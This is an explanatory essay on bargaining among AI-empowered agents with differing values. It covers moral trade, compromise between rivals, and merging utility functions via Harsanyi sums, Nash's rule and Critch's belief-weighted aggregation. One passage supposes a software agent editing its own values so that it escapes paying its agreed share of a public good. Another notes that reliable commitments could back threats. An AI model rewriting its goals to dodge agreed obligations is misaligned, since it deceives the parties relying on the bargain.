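# Trade, Moral Trade and Merged Values: Whether Bargaining Among AI-Empowered Agents Preserves or Blends Diverse Values

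## What it means to trade across values and what it means to merge them

Economists mostly study bargains between buyers and sellers who each want something for themselves. A smaller, newer literature studies bargains between parties who disagree about what the world should be like, and the possibility that advanced AI will bargain for them or be one of the parties. In a trade, each party gives something up, gets something back and keeps pursuing its own values. In a merger, the parties replace themselves, or their goals, with one agent that pursues a combination of those goals. Dai (2008) posed the choice between trading and merging for AI systems in *trade or merge?*, and people and states will also face it once they can hand their decisions to an AI system.

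### Two groups and one territory

Suppose two groups of equal strength claim an empty territory of 100 tracts, 50 in the mountains and 50 on the coast. One group wants wilderness and cares most about the mountains, where the rare animals live. The other wants cities and cares most about the coast, where a port could thrive. Each group's score runs from 0 to 100, where 100 means it gets the whole territory. A wild mountain tract is worth 1.5 points to the wilderness group, and a wild coastal tract is worth 0.5. A built-up coastal tract is worth 1.5 points to the city group, and a built-up mountain tract is worth 0.5. Neither group gets any points for land used for the other's purpose.

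A rule like this, which gives every outcome a number so that an agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers, is a utility function. The numbers represent only preferences, so if both groups score 75, they aren't necessarily equally happy.

The groups could fight. Each has an even chance of taking everything, so each expects 50 points, less whatever the fighting destroys. They could instead split both kinds of land evenly, which also gives each group 50 points (25 good tracts at 1.5 and 25 poor ones at 0.5). If the wilderness group then traded its coastal tracts for the city group's mountain tracts, each would have 75. Or they could give all the land to a single manager, such as an AI system, bound to maximize the sum of the two scores. The manager would leave every mountain tract wild, because that adds 1.5 points to the sum and building there would add only 0.5. It would build on every coastal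 tract for the same reason, and each group would again have 75.

| Option | Wilderness group | City group | Whose values decide what happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | 50 (expected) | 50 (expected) | The winner's |
| Divide | 50 | 50 | Each group's, on its own half |
| Trade | 75 | 75 | Each group's, on its own land |
| Appoint a manager | 75 | 75 | One combination of the two |

The trade and the manager produce the same map. They differ when a new decision comes up, for instance when someone finds copper under the mountains. After a trade, the two owners still have different aims and may have to bargain again, while the manager can decide using its one function.

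The disagreement point is what each group would get without a bargain, which here is 50 points. Each group's gains from trade are the 25 points it gets beyond that, judged by its own values. The result is also Pareto-efficient, meaning that nobody can improve it for one group without making the other worse off. The even division is not Pareto-efficient, because the swap helps both groups. A Pareto-efficient outcome can still be unfair. For example, keeping the whole territory wild is Pareto-efficient, but it gives the city group nothing.

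Gains like these arise even without two kinds of land, whenever each side cares more about some parts of what it wants than about others. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines a contest between deep ecologists, who want to keep ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering of wild animals even if that means losing most habitats. If they fight with even odds, each side expects 50 points out of 100. But the ecologists may care more about large animals and the variety of species than about the number of insects. The welfarists could then remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, and keep some of everything. Tomasik values that deal at roughly 60 points for each side. The figures are invented to illustrate how the gain arises.

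If the parties are unequal, the disagreement point moves. Suppose the wilderness group would win a fight four times out of five. It now expects 80 from fighting and will refuse a deal worth 75. The city group would have to add at least ten coastal tracts to its offer, which would cut its own score to 60, still far more than the 20 it expects from a fight. Many deals lie between the least that one group would accept and the most that the other would give. A standard rule, which the mathematician John Nash proposed, picks the deal that maximizes the product of the two groups' gains over fighting. Here it gives the wilderness group the mountains and about 23 coastal tracts, for scores of about 87 for the wilderness group and 40 for the city group.

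The manager has to represent relative power as a bargaining weight, which sets how much each party's utility counts in the combination. With equal weights, the manager draws the map described above, and the map stays the same as long as the wilderness group has between a quarter and three quarters of the total weight. Above three quarters, the manager would make the whole coast wild as well, and below a quarter, it would build on every mountain.

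Tomasik argues that compromises will follow power, whether or not people think that is fair. A party may also have leverage beyond its chance of winning a fight. In one of his examples, an agent that wants only paperclips has twice the power of an agent that wants only staples, so one would expect them to split resources two to one. If someone then invents a staple with room for a paperclip inside, the agent that wants staples can ask for more than a third of the resources, because it has something extra to offer.

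So far, each extra tract of a given kind has been worth as much as the last, so the groups' values have been linear. Agents with linear values are indifferent between half of something for certain and an even chance of all of it. Tomasik notes that if their aims also exclude each other completely and all the land is alike, a settlement gains them nothing over a gamble, apart from the damage they avoid. This changes if values are diminishing, meaning that each extra unit of resources is worth less than the last. Suppose the wilderness group mainly wants every species to survive somewhere, so ten mountain tracts give it 90 points. Getting those ten tracts for certain is worth much more to it than an even chance of getting all the land, and the city group can build on the other ninety and score 95.

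*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, applies the same reasoning on a much larger scale. People content with a pleasant, familiar utopia could have the Milky Way, while people who want as much wellbeing as possible could have all the other reachable galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they want.

Some agents might also value each extra unit of resources more than the last. If value grows with the square of resources, half the resources give only a quarter of the value, so such an agent would rather gamble for the whole. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

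### Who the parties are and what AI could change

The wilderness group might be a person, a charity or a state, with an AI system to represent it. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) describes AI agents as autonomous software that searches, negotiates and transacts for a human principal, the person whose goals the software serves. Simple versions already exist. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played three bargaining games in groups of three, with a language model as their advisor, coach or delegate. For states, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* discusses treaties to share resources, which major powers would agree to before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. AI systems would probably help to monitor and enforce the terms.

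An AI system could also be a party itself, with goals that came from its training and that no human principal shares. It need not have feelings to be one. In Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that an AI system need only act as though it can make deals. The term "AI-empowered agents" covers both principals with AI delegates and AI systems that bargain for themselves.

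The most immediate change AI could bring is to make trades easier to arrange and enforce. Two groups with two kinds of land can find the right swap in an afternoon, but ten thousand groups with ten thousand different tracts could not, because each would have to find partners, work out what they would accept, agree on terms and check that everyone complied. Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to lower the costs of search, communication and contracting, but also to create new frictions, such as congestion and prices that are harder to understand. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, imagines AI agents as people's faithful representatives, able to "mobilise, negotiate, and verify" cheaply. Forethought goes further and pictures huge numbers of superintelligent delegates with ample time to look for arrangements that suit everyone.

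Easy negotiation is of little use if the parties can't rely on the result. Even if the wilderness group gives up its coastal tracts today, the city group may want the mountains too in fifty years. Forethought suggests that superintelligence could make contracts iron-clad. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* sketches a future in which power-sharing agreements hold because AI lets the parties bind themselves and lets third parties enforce the terms. But reliable commitments would also work for threats. A party could commit to doing something that another party hates unless that party meets its demands.

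AI might also make goals negotiable. A person who loves wild places can't choose to love cities in exchange for a good offer, but a software agent's goals may be editable. Two agents could then each rewrite themselves to pursue a single function that combines both their goals, without needing a separate manager. Editing would also give agents a new way to cheat. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) points out that an agent might avoid paying its share of something everyone has agreed to fund by altering itself so that it no longer values it.

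### What a bargain can change

When the two groups swap tracts, the bargain changes what each of them owns. Each then does as it likes with its land.

A bargain can change what a party does without changing who owns what. The city group might keep the coast but darken its streets while birds migrate, and in return the wilderness group might let a railway through the mountains. The city group still doesn't care about birds and darkens its streets only to get the railway. When the parties' reasons are moral, *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) calls this kind of exchange moral trade. Afterwards, each party thinks that the world is better or that its moral duties are better met.

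A bargain can also change what a party values. The city group could agree to start caring about birds, if it had some way to do so. Appointing the manager has much the same effect. People in both groups may always love forests or skylines, but the manager's function, which includes some of each group's preferences, now determines what happens to the land.

Some cases fall between these categories. Ord borrows Aristotle's idea that people who keep acting justly or bravely tend to become just or brave. Similarly, a city that darkens its streets every spring for a century might end up with citizens who care about birds. A contract could also fix every future use of every tract. Both groups would then keep their values but have nothing left to decide, which in practice is hard to distinguish from a merger.

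### Diversity of values and diversity of outcomes

A world can be uniform even if it contains many value systems, and varied even if it is under only one.

Diversity of values means the number and variety of value systems held by those who have power. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* uses the idea in this sense. In its models, powerholders differ about as much as two people picked at random, but the paper warns that a small group that seized power together would probably be much more alike, so the number of powerholders can overstate the diversity of their values. Diversity of outcomes is the variety of societies, lives and things that exist.

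In the territory example, suppose an architect invents a wooded suburb that gives each group 80% of what it would get from having a tract entirely its own way. If the suburb covers the whole territory, both groups score 80, up from 75 under the swap. The suburb is a hybrid good, which is a use of resources that satisfies two or more value systems well at once. Forethought gives the example of a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise, which could please people who care only about bliss as well as people who care mainly about wisdom. Both groups would agree to the suburb without changing their minds about anything, but the territory would have no wilderness left and no city.

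*Moral public goods are a big deal* gives a much larger example, in which a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with something everybody values a little, such as flourishing civilisations. Suppose that each person values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of the shared good, and that both values are linear in the number of galaxies. Without an agreement, everyone makes simulations, and the result is a million different galaxies. If they all agree to switch, each person gets a million galaxies of the shared good, which they value a thousand times as much as one galaxy of their own simulations. The shared good is a moral public good because many people want it to exist for moral reasons, whoever provides it. The agreement is hard to sustain, because each person would do even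 better if everyone else switched and they did not. If it holds, a million people with different values all use their galaxies for the same thing.

A single agent can also produce a varied world. With equal weights, and before anyone has thought of the suburb, the manager keeps wild mountains next to a built-up coast, even though it is one agent with one function. An agent could also value variety for its own sake. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) proposes a theory of value on which each further near-copy of a good experience eventually adds less than the one before, so a world is better for having many different kinds. An agent that followed this theory would have reason to build an extremely varied world even with nobody to bargain with. The same essay argues that on most standard theories, the best use of a fixed stock of resources would be to keep making copies of whichever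 life yields the most wellbeing per unit of resources. A lone agent might therefore produce a varied world or a uniform one, depending on its function.

So a map of the territory wouldn't show whether bargaining had preserved the two groups' values or blended them into one. The wild mountains and the busy coast could belong to two owners who still disagree, or to one manager acting on values that neither group originally held.

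## The philosophical case for moral trade

Ord opens *Moral Trade* with the example of Victoria, a vegetarian who wants to reduce the suffering of farmed animals, and her friend Paul, who gives 10% of his income to charities that help people in poor countries. Paul eats meat because it is convenient, and he doesn't think animals matter morally. Each wishes the other would do a little more, so they agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and Victoria will give 1% of her income to fight poverty. Either can end the arrangement at any time, and once a year they ask each other how it is going.

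### How both sides gain

An example with invented numbers illustrates why both accept. Suppose the deal adds $400 a year to Victoria's donations. Paul already gives enough to such charities that he values another dollar for the poor about as much as a dollar for himself, so her extra $400 is worth about $400 to him. He would put the inconvenience of going without meat at $100. Victoria also cares about poverty, but she values a dollar for the poor at only 20 cents. She would pay up to $1,000 for someone else to go without meat for a year.

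| What happens | Worth to Victoria | Worth to Paul |
|---|---|---|
| Neither acts | $0 | $0 |
| Only Victoria gives | −$320 | +$400 |
| Only Paul gives up meat | +$1,000 | −$100 |
| Both act | +$680 | +$300 |

Neither will act alone, but both prefer the last row to the first. Any extra donation between $100 and $1,250 a year would leave both better off, so they still have to bargain over the amount.

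The trade produces a gain because Paul and Victoria care about animals and the poor to different degrees. Being a vegetarian would cost Paul the equivalent of $100 in inconvenience, and Victoria values it at $1,000. If he cared enough about animals to accept that inconvenience, he would already be a vegetarian and would have nothing to sell. Victoria, likewise, would already be giving to the poor if she valued a dollar for them as highly as he does.

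People who directly oppose each other can also trade if they agree about something else. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. The two gifts would roughly cancel out, so they agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam, which both support. The deal can appeal to both even if each thinks their own side spends money twice as well as the other. Each then sees the two original gifts as equivalent to a net $500 for their own side, and will prefer the deal if a dollar to Oxfam is more than a quarter as good as a dollar to their own campaign.

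Ord formally defines moral trade as trade "made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". This covers pure moral trade, in which both sides have moral reasons, and mixed cases, in which only one side does. For example, Victoria might pay a stranger to give up meat, and the stranger might agree just for the money. The definition excludes a trade in which two charity directors swap a car for a website redesign. Both may think the swap does good, but they could have made it even if they agreed on every moral question.

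### Why it helps to care about different things

Krzysztof Pelc, a professor of international relations at Oxford, develops the point about strength of concern in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, an early draft he presented in January 2025 at GRIPE, a seminar series hosted at UCLA. It was still a workshop paper in February 2026, when he presented it at Nuffield College under a new title.

Pelc imagines a vegetarian and a campaigner for open-source software, who objects to proprietary programs on moral grounds. The vegetarian hardly cares which software she uses, and the campaigner hardly cares what he eats. So she could use only open-source software for a year in exchange for him eating no meat, without either giving up much. Pelc calls such concerns "pet issues" and argues that the more people have them, the more room there is for moral trade. Diplomats do something similar when they link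 issues. If talks stall on one issue, they add another so that each side can give way on the one it cares about less.

In the limiting case, everyone in a population cares intensely about one issue, no two people share an issue, and trade is frictionless. Everyone would then agree to do what each other person wanted on that person's issue. Pelc argues that these people would be as satisfied, by their own moral standards, as a population that agreed about everything. That seems too strong, because thousands of small sacrifices would add up. But if it worked, they would all behave the same way while still holding different values.

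Political polarization makes such trades harder. Once opinions on climate, religion and vaccines all line up with party, two opponents have trouble finding an issue that only one of them cares about. They can still do what Rebecca and Christopher did, but Pelc's equations suggest that strong feelings don't increase the gains from that kind of trade. Suppose a Democrat and a Republican each have $100 to give either to their party or to public parks. Each dollar given to a party benefits its supporter by *g* and harms the opponent by *g*, while each dollar given to parks benefits both donors by *a*. If both give to their parties, the gifts cancel and each donor gets 0. If both give to parks, each gets 200*a*, so the gain from the deal doesn't depend on *g*, the strength of partisan feeling. But *g* does affect the temptation to cheat. A donor who secretly gives to the party while the other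 keeps the deal gets 100*g* + 100*a*, which is more than 200*a* whenever *g* is larger than *a*. Strong feelings therefore make more room for trade when the two sides feel strongly about different things, but mostly give them a reason to cheat when they feel strongly about the same thing.

Pelc also contrasts moral trade with ordinary trade in a way that bears on whether anyone would want to preserve diverse values. Someone who loves raspberries is lucky to meet someone who prefers blueberries, because they can swap. Victoria, by contrast, would rather Paul cared about animals as she does, even though she would then have nobody to trade with. Pelc concludes that someone trying to maximize moral satisfaction would bring about as much agreement as possible and arrange trades only over the remaining disagreements. On this view, moral trade reduces what the traders lose by disagreeing but gives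 them no reason to want disagreement.

### Why moral trades are hard to arrange

In the table above, each friend does best by breaking the deal while the other keeps it. Victoria can't watch every meal Paul eats, whereas a greengrocer's customer can see the apples. Ord calls this a problem of factual trust and thinks ordinary remedies can deal with much of it. Friends may believe each other. Others can show receipts for their donations and call the deal off if the other side stops complying. They can also put money in escrow with a third party, and lose it if they cheat. Ord adds that people who think it is always wrong to lie or break a promise make good partners. Most consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, would think it right to break a deal if that did more good and nobody could punish them.

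It is harder to know whether the other side would have acted anyway. Paul may have been about to give up meat for his health, in which case Victoria gains nothing from the deal. Ord calls confidence on this point counterfactual trust, and admits that contract law can't provide it. Even Paul may not know what he would have done. Long deals help with compliance, because each side wants to keep the deal going, but they make this problem worse, because nobody can say what Paul would have been eating ten years later. Ord suggests keeping deals short, perhaps a year, and making them with people whose word one can trust. That would work for friends but would rule out much of the large market he hopes for.

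Ordinary trade seldom has this problem, because buyers know that a shop won't give them milk for free. Kaufman, in *Counterfactual Trust* (2014), points out that when the problem does arise, the trade usually looks like extortion. Suppose a homeowner offers, for a fee, not to build a second storey that would block a neighbour's view of the sea. If the homeowner really wants the extra floor, but less than the neighbour wants the view, both gain from the deal. But the neighbour can't tell whether the plan is real or a way to get paid. Kaufman worries that if many people were paying others to be vegetarian, some would eat meat only so they could be paid to stop. Extortion is a much bigger danger between powerful agents, who can threaten far worse.

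Ord accepts that such incentives could destroy much of the value of moral trade in some areas. He doubts that they could make things worse overall, because people who believed their offers were doing harm would stop making them. This reply is weaker for a large market than for a pair of friends. One buyer's offer might do good on balance from that buyer's point of view, even if people learned from thousands of such offers that they could gain by behaving badly first.

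People can also lie about how much they care. Paul might claim that he would miss meat terribly and hold out for $1,000, while Victoria insists that she can't go above $200. If neither gives in, they lose a deal that would have helped them both. Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Trade among moral agents with information asymmetries*, studied a related problem in a model of ordinary trade, where a seller doesn't know how much a buyer values an item and may set the price too high. The problem disappears if each trader gives even slight weight to how they would fare if the other side used the same strategy. Altruism can also solve it, but only if the traders care a good deal about each other. If moral traders resemble the people in this model, a modest sense of fair play might be enough. But the model doesn't address the problem of what Paul would have done without the trade.

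Some moral views seem to forbid the exchange itself. A person who thinks lying is always wrong can't agree to lie as part of a trade, but none of Ord's examples requires anyone to break such a rule. A vegetarian might think her own refusal to eat meat matters far more than what others eat. Ord replies that if she refuses because animals suffer, she presumably cares at least a little about the suffering other people cause. Others hold that a good deed done for payment has no moral worth. Ord answers that the poor are still better off, and that societies already give people selfish reasons to behave well, for example by threatening murderers with prison.

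The philosopher Simon May has argued that the only reasons for moral compromise in politics are pragmatic, not principled. *How moral disagreement may ground principled moral compromise* disputes this, but the case for moral trade doesn't depend on who is right, because Ord's traders need only a pragmatic reason. Ord's replies have less force against people who refuse to trade what they hold sacred for anything else, since they may reject an offer without weighing its results.

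Finally, a deal that pleases both sides may make the world worse by everyone else's standards. Ord thinks this is very unlikely to outweigh the benefits as long as people of all views take part. But people can take part only if they have something to offer, and those with the least power often don't.

### Compromise between rivals

If Victoria and Paul can't agree, they go on as before. Tomasik argues that even rivals who would otherwise fight for control should usually prefer a settlement. In his contest between ecologists and animal welfarists, a deal beats an even fight because each side can first give up the things it minds losing least. Tomasik illustrates this with a formula in which the ecologists get 100 − *w*²/100 points when the welfarists get *w*. The welfarists' first 20 points reduce the ecologists' score by only 4, while their last 20 reduce it by 36.

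A fight allows no such easy concessions, because the winner takes everything. If the ecologists would win four times out of five, Nash's rule gives them about 88 points under this formula and the welfarists about 34, compared with 80 and 20 on average from fighting.

Tomasik notes that rivals with linear values can gain too. If one side wants paperclips and the other wants flourishing minds, the first mainly needs planets with iron and carbon and the second mainly needs stars for energy, so they can trade. If a side has diminishing values, a settlement also works like insurance. Someone who wants only a single immortal copy of themselves, and has a tiny chance of winning control of the future, would gain enormously from a deal that guaranteed the copy, while the others would give up almost nothing. A settlement can be attractive even when only one side is cautious, just as an insurance company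 can sell policies to people who fear small losses without fearing them itself.

A side's share should depend on its chance of winning, which Tomasik ties to its money, its political and cultural influence, its technology and its potential to grow. He compares this to valuing a start-up. A small movement that expects to grow shouldn't settle too early, though it may regret holding out. For example, Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that on the stock market by 2012. Tomasik expects concern for wild animals to grow, so he wouldn't accept much less for it now just because few people share it. Counting future growth makes agreement harder, because the two sides can disagree about the future as well as their present strength, and each has a reason to exaggerate.

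Compromise is less common than its apparent benefits would suggest. Tomasik suggests that opposed charities don't cancel out their donations because each side may be overconfident about its effectiveness, or because donors may mainly want to show which side they are on. Some charities also do other work that cancelling would stop. Planned Parenthood, for example, provides many services besides lobbying for abortion rights.

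People have tried moral trade a few times. In the 2000 and 2004 US presidential elections, websites helped thousands of people look for partners to swap votes with. For example, a Ralph Nader supporter in a closely fought state could vote for Al Gore while a Gore supporter in a safe state voted for Nader. Before the 2012 election, the site Repledge planned to match donations to the two main parties and send the matched money to charity. It closed before making any trades, and Ord blamed unsettled legal questions. The Federal Election Commission approved the plan in *AO 2015-08* (2015), but according to Pelc the platform never ran for lack of money. Its founder had put the cost at $2 million. Vote swapping may have got further partly because it was cheap and each deal was over by election day.

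In *Possible Ways to Promote Compromise* (2013), Tomasik recommends institutions that would make settlements easier to reach and keep. He favours democracy because it gives the losing side a peaceful way to try again, but notes that it depends on a strong rule of law, since nobody will compromise unless they trust the bargain to hold. He expects trade to make countries less willing to fight, though he concedes it didn't prevent the First World War. He also wants governments to be more open with one another. The physicist Leo Szilard even suggested protecting foreign spies from prosecution, because they might be the only people who could convince an enemy that no surprise attack was coming.

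Tomasik hopes for an eventual world government that could enforce bargains between states. In the meantime, he draws on the political scientist Robert Keohane, who recommended clear rules with monitoring and penalties, standing institutions that make each new deal easier to reach, and assurances that the parties will keep dealing with each other. Such assurances are hard to give in a race to build the first artificial general intelligence, because the winner might have no opponent left to hold it to its promises. Tomasik notes that the rivals could still reward or punish each other at earlier stages of the race. He considers how to make compromises hold in such conditions an urgent research question.

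### What the parties keep

After the deal, Paul eats differently and Victoria spends her money differently, but neither has changed their mind. Paul still thinks animals don't matter, and if Victoria stopped giving, he would probably go back to meat. Moral trade changes what people do without changing their values, at least at first.

Ten years without meat might change Paul's mind about eating animals. Ord uses Aristotle's point about habit to recommend moral trade to virtue ethicists, who care about people's character. They would see it as a further benefit if acting compassionately made Paul more compassionate. But this change would also undermine the trade, because once Paul avoided meat for the animals' sake, Victoria would have no reason to keep paying him. The two would also disagree about less than before.

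As a historical example, Tomasik suggests that Europeans came to value religious tolerance partly because their religious wars had been so destructive, and that formal agreements such as the Peace of Westphalia helped. He also treats a blend of values as a kind of compromise. If every ecologist and welfarist came to give both causes equal weight, they would choose roughly the policies that two equally strong camps would have reached by bargaining. He thinks both camps should welcome this, as long as the blend reflects their relative power. After such a blend, though, nobody would hold either of the original views.

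Trading might also make people more trustworthy or tolerant without changing their views on issues such as animals or guns. Anomaly (2017) argues in *Trust, Trade, and Moral Progress* that market exchange makes people more trustworthy. Pelc's early draft found no statistically significant evidence that completing a hypothetical trade made partisans friendlier to the other side, but the abstract of the later version, *Moral Trade Under Polarization*, suggests that trading may make them more tolerant.

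Habit could instead lead Paul to give less thought to animals than he did before, if he comes to see avoiding meat as a service he sells. The case for moral trade requires only that both sides prefer the deal when they make it, so we can't infer from it whether Paul's values are more likely to change or stay the same.

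## What a merged utility function keeps and what it loses

A trade doesn't change Paul's values, at least at first. In a merger, the parties decide at the outset what the new agent will value, usually by giving it a weighted sum of their own utility functions.

### Why the formula is a sum

The argument for adding utilities comes from the economist John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Harsanyi was interested in the preferences of an impartial planner for society, but his theorem applies equally well to two parties designing a joint agent. It assumes that the parties and the joint agent all rank gambles by expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and that everyone agrees on those probabilities. It also assumes that if every party is indifferent between two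 prospects, the joint agent is too.

The two groups and their territory illustrate why these assumptions lead to a sum. Suppose the manager tosses a fair coin and makes the whole territory wild on heads and urban on tails. Each group expects 50 points. Splitting both kinds of land evenly also gives each group 50, so both groups are indifferent between the toss and the split, and the manager must be too. Because the manager ranks gambles by expected utility, it must value the toss, and therefore the even split, exactly halfway between an all-wild territory and an all-urban one.

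The same reasoning works for other odds and other pairs of outcomes. As one group's score rises, the manager's utility has to change at a constant rate, whatever the other group's score is. The only formula that behaves like this is a weighted sum, apart from an added constant that never affects a choice:

*U* = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂

Here *U*₁ and *U*₂ are the parties' utility functions, and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are their bargaining weights. A weight could still be negative, but the parties can rule that out by also requiring the manager to prefer whatever they both prefer.

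The formula leaves no room for a separate concern with fairness. With equal weights, the manager is indifferent between scores of 50 each and scores of 100 and 0. Many people would want to add a term for equality. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post about what an AI system should value if it acts for all of humanity, argues against this on the grounds that our intuitions about sharing out good things are a poor guide to sharing out utility. If a tenth tract matters less to a group than its first, for example, the group's utility function already reflects that. But this doesn't answer every worry about fairness. With equal weights, the manager is also indifferent between tossing a coin for the territory and giving it all to one group, although only the coin toss gives the other group a chance. Someone who thinks this chance matters has a reason to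 reject Harsanyi's assumptions.

### Weights mean nothing without a scale

Multiplying every number in a party's utility function by ten doesn't change the preferences it represents. If the wilderness group scored the territory from 0 to 1,000 instead of 0 to 100, it would still make the same choices, but the manager would make different ones. With equal weights, the manager would now get 5 points from a wild coastal tract and 1.5 from a built-up one, so it would turn the whole coast wild and leave the city group with nothing.

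So "equal weights" has no clear meaning until the parties fix their scales. They could set each party's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 100, as the territory example does. They could instead set the disagreement point at 0, or look for an outcome they agree matters equally to both. Each convention produces a different merged agent, and a party that would do better under one has a reason to argue for it.

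Philosophers have raised a related problem for Harsanyi, who used the theorem to support utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize total wellbeing. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* explains what John Broome calls the standard objection, that the utility numbers a planner adds up under the theorem represent preferences and may not measure wellbeing. This matters less in a merger, because the parties only want an agent that serves their preferences. But it does mean they can't use wellbeing to set the scales, and will have to bargain over the scales and weights together.

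Nash's rule avoids the problem because it multiplies the parties' gains instead of adding them. If one party multiplies its numbers by ten, the product for every possible deal also becomes ten times larger, so the same deal still has the largest product.

### Dividing one unit of resources

Suppose two parties have one unit of a uniform resource, such as energy. They can use it to make *a*, which only party 1 values, or *b*, which only party 2 values. Party 1 has the stronger position, so the merged agent gives party 1's utility a weight of 0.6 and party 2's a weight of 0.4.

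If both parties have linear values, the agent maximizes 0.6*a* + 0.4*b*. Every unit of the resource, from the first to the last, adds 0.6 if it goes to *a* and 0.4 if it goes to *b*. The agent therefore makes only *a*, and Party 2 gets nothing even though it has 40% of the weight in the formula.

If the parties' values have diminishing returns, the agent instead divides resources between them. Suppose each party's utility is the square root of what it gets, so the agent maximizes 0.6√*a* + 0.4√*b*. The first bit of *b* is now extremely valuable, so the agent moves resources to *b* until a little more of either would add the same amount to the total. This happens when *a*/*b* = (0.6/0.4)² = 2.25, or about 69% *a* and 31% *b*. With logarithmic values, whose returns diminish faster, the split would be 60% *a* and 40% *b*.

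| Rule | Linear values | Square-root values |
|---|---|---|
| Sum with weights 0.6 and 0.4 | All *a* | 69% *a*, 31% *b* |
| Sum with weights 0.51 and 0.49 | All *a* | 52% *a*, 48% *b* |
| Sum with equal weights | Any split is equally good | Half each |
| Nash's rule, if both get nothing without a deal | Half each | Half each |

Nash's rule gives half each even with linear values, because the product *a* × *b* is largest when the two are equal. No weighted sum can be relied on to do the same, even though *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) proves that every efficient plan maximizes some weighted sum. A graph shows why such a sum exists for each efficient plan. Each plan is a point, with one party's expected utility on each axis. The parties can toss a coin between any two plans, so the points fill a shape with no dents. A ruler laid against the outer edge at any point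 touches the shape without cutting into it, and its slope gives the weights for which the plan at that point is best.

With linear values and a uniform resource, however, the outer edge is a straight line from "all *a*" to "all *b*". If the agent weights the two values equally, every division of the resource along that line gives the same weighted sum. An even split therefore maximizes the sum, but an agent guided only by the sum has no reason to choose it over any other division. If the weights differ even slightly, the sum is highest when the whole resource goes to the value with more weight.

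The parties can repair this with a lottery. Before they merge, they toss a fair coin to decide whose utility function gets the larger weight. Each then has an even chance of getting everything, which a party with linear values considers exactly as good as getting half the resource for certain. If party 1 is stronger, they can use odds of 60 to 40 in its favor instead. Neither party has a complaint before the toss, but afterwards the world contains only *a* or only *b*, so one party gets nothing it values. Parties with square-root values wouldn't accept the lottery, because an even chance of everything is worth 0.5 to them and half for certain is worth about 0.71.

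The parties could instead build an agent that always divides things evenly, but it would violate Harsanyi's assumptions. Both parties are indifferent between an even split and a coin toss for everything, so Harsanyi's joint agent must be indifferent too, but this agent prefers the split. The parties could also skip the merger and each take half. When they have linear values and the resource is uniform, dividing it reliably keeps both goals in the world, which maximizing a weighted sum does not.

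The result is much less extreme when resources differ. They did in the territory, where a manager with a linear formula kept both wilderness and city over a wide range of weights. A hybrid good that served both goals could also preserve the weaker party's goal.

### When the parties disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities, but real parties often don't. Critch's main result covers parties with different beliefs as well as different values, who still disagree even though each knows what the other believes.

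In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will decide how to share a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always splits the cake evenly, each gets 20. If they instead tell it to give Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, Alice expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 by her own beliefs, and Bob expects the same by his. Both prefer this plan, even though their expectations can't both be right, since no way of sharing the cake gives them more than 40 in total.

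A robot with fixed weights can't carry out the plan. With equal weights it splits the cake, because two halves add up to 40 and a whole cake gives only 30. It would give Alice a whole cake only if her weight were at least two thirds, and if her weight were any higher, it would give her the whole cake whether it was red or green.

Critch proves that an efficient joint agent must use each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party. It must also multiply each party's weight by the probability that party had assigned to what the agent has since observed. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so we can rescale them to add up to 1.

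Suppose two parties start with equal weights. The agent then observes something to which party 1 had given a probability of 0.8 and party 2 a probability of 0.2. The weights become 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or 0.8 and 0.2 after rescaling. After a second observation with the same probabilities, they become 0.64 and 0.04, which rescale to about 0.94 and 0.06. Each such observation multiplies the ratio of the weights by four, so after ten of them it is more than a million to one.

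This can eliminate one party's goal even if both parties' values have diminishing returns. With square-root values and equal weights, the agent would divide a unit of resources evenly. After one observation, party 2 would get about 6%, and after two, about 0.4%. Party 2 agreed to this because it expected its own predictions to do better. But an agent that merges two sets of values and runs for a long time may end up serving only the values of the party that forecast better, whatever their merits.

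If the parties have the same beliefs, they give every observation the same probability, so the weights never change and Critch's rule becomes Harsanyi's fixed sum. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) applies the same reasoning to contracts, treaties and joint ventures. Two states with different expectations could each expect to gain from a treaty that gave more influence to whichever state turned out to be right.

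Critch notes that the joint agent, oddly, behaves as if it were unsure which party was right about everything, so it treats evidence for Alice's view of the world as evidence that her goals are correct too. Nobody has to believe this for the rule to be efficient. He also lists problems that the result leaves open. Efficiency alone doesn't determine the starting weights, and the parties may misreport their beliefs, their values or what they could get without a deal. If one party has seen evidence that the other hasn't, they might also want to trade that information before they bet on it.

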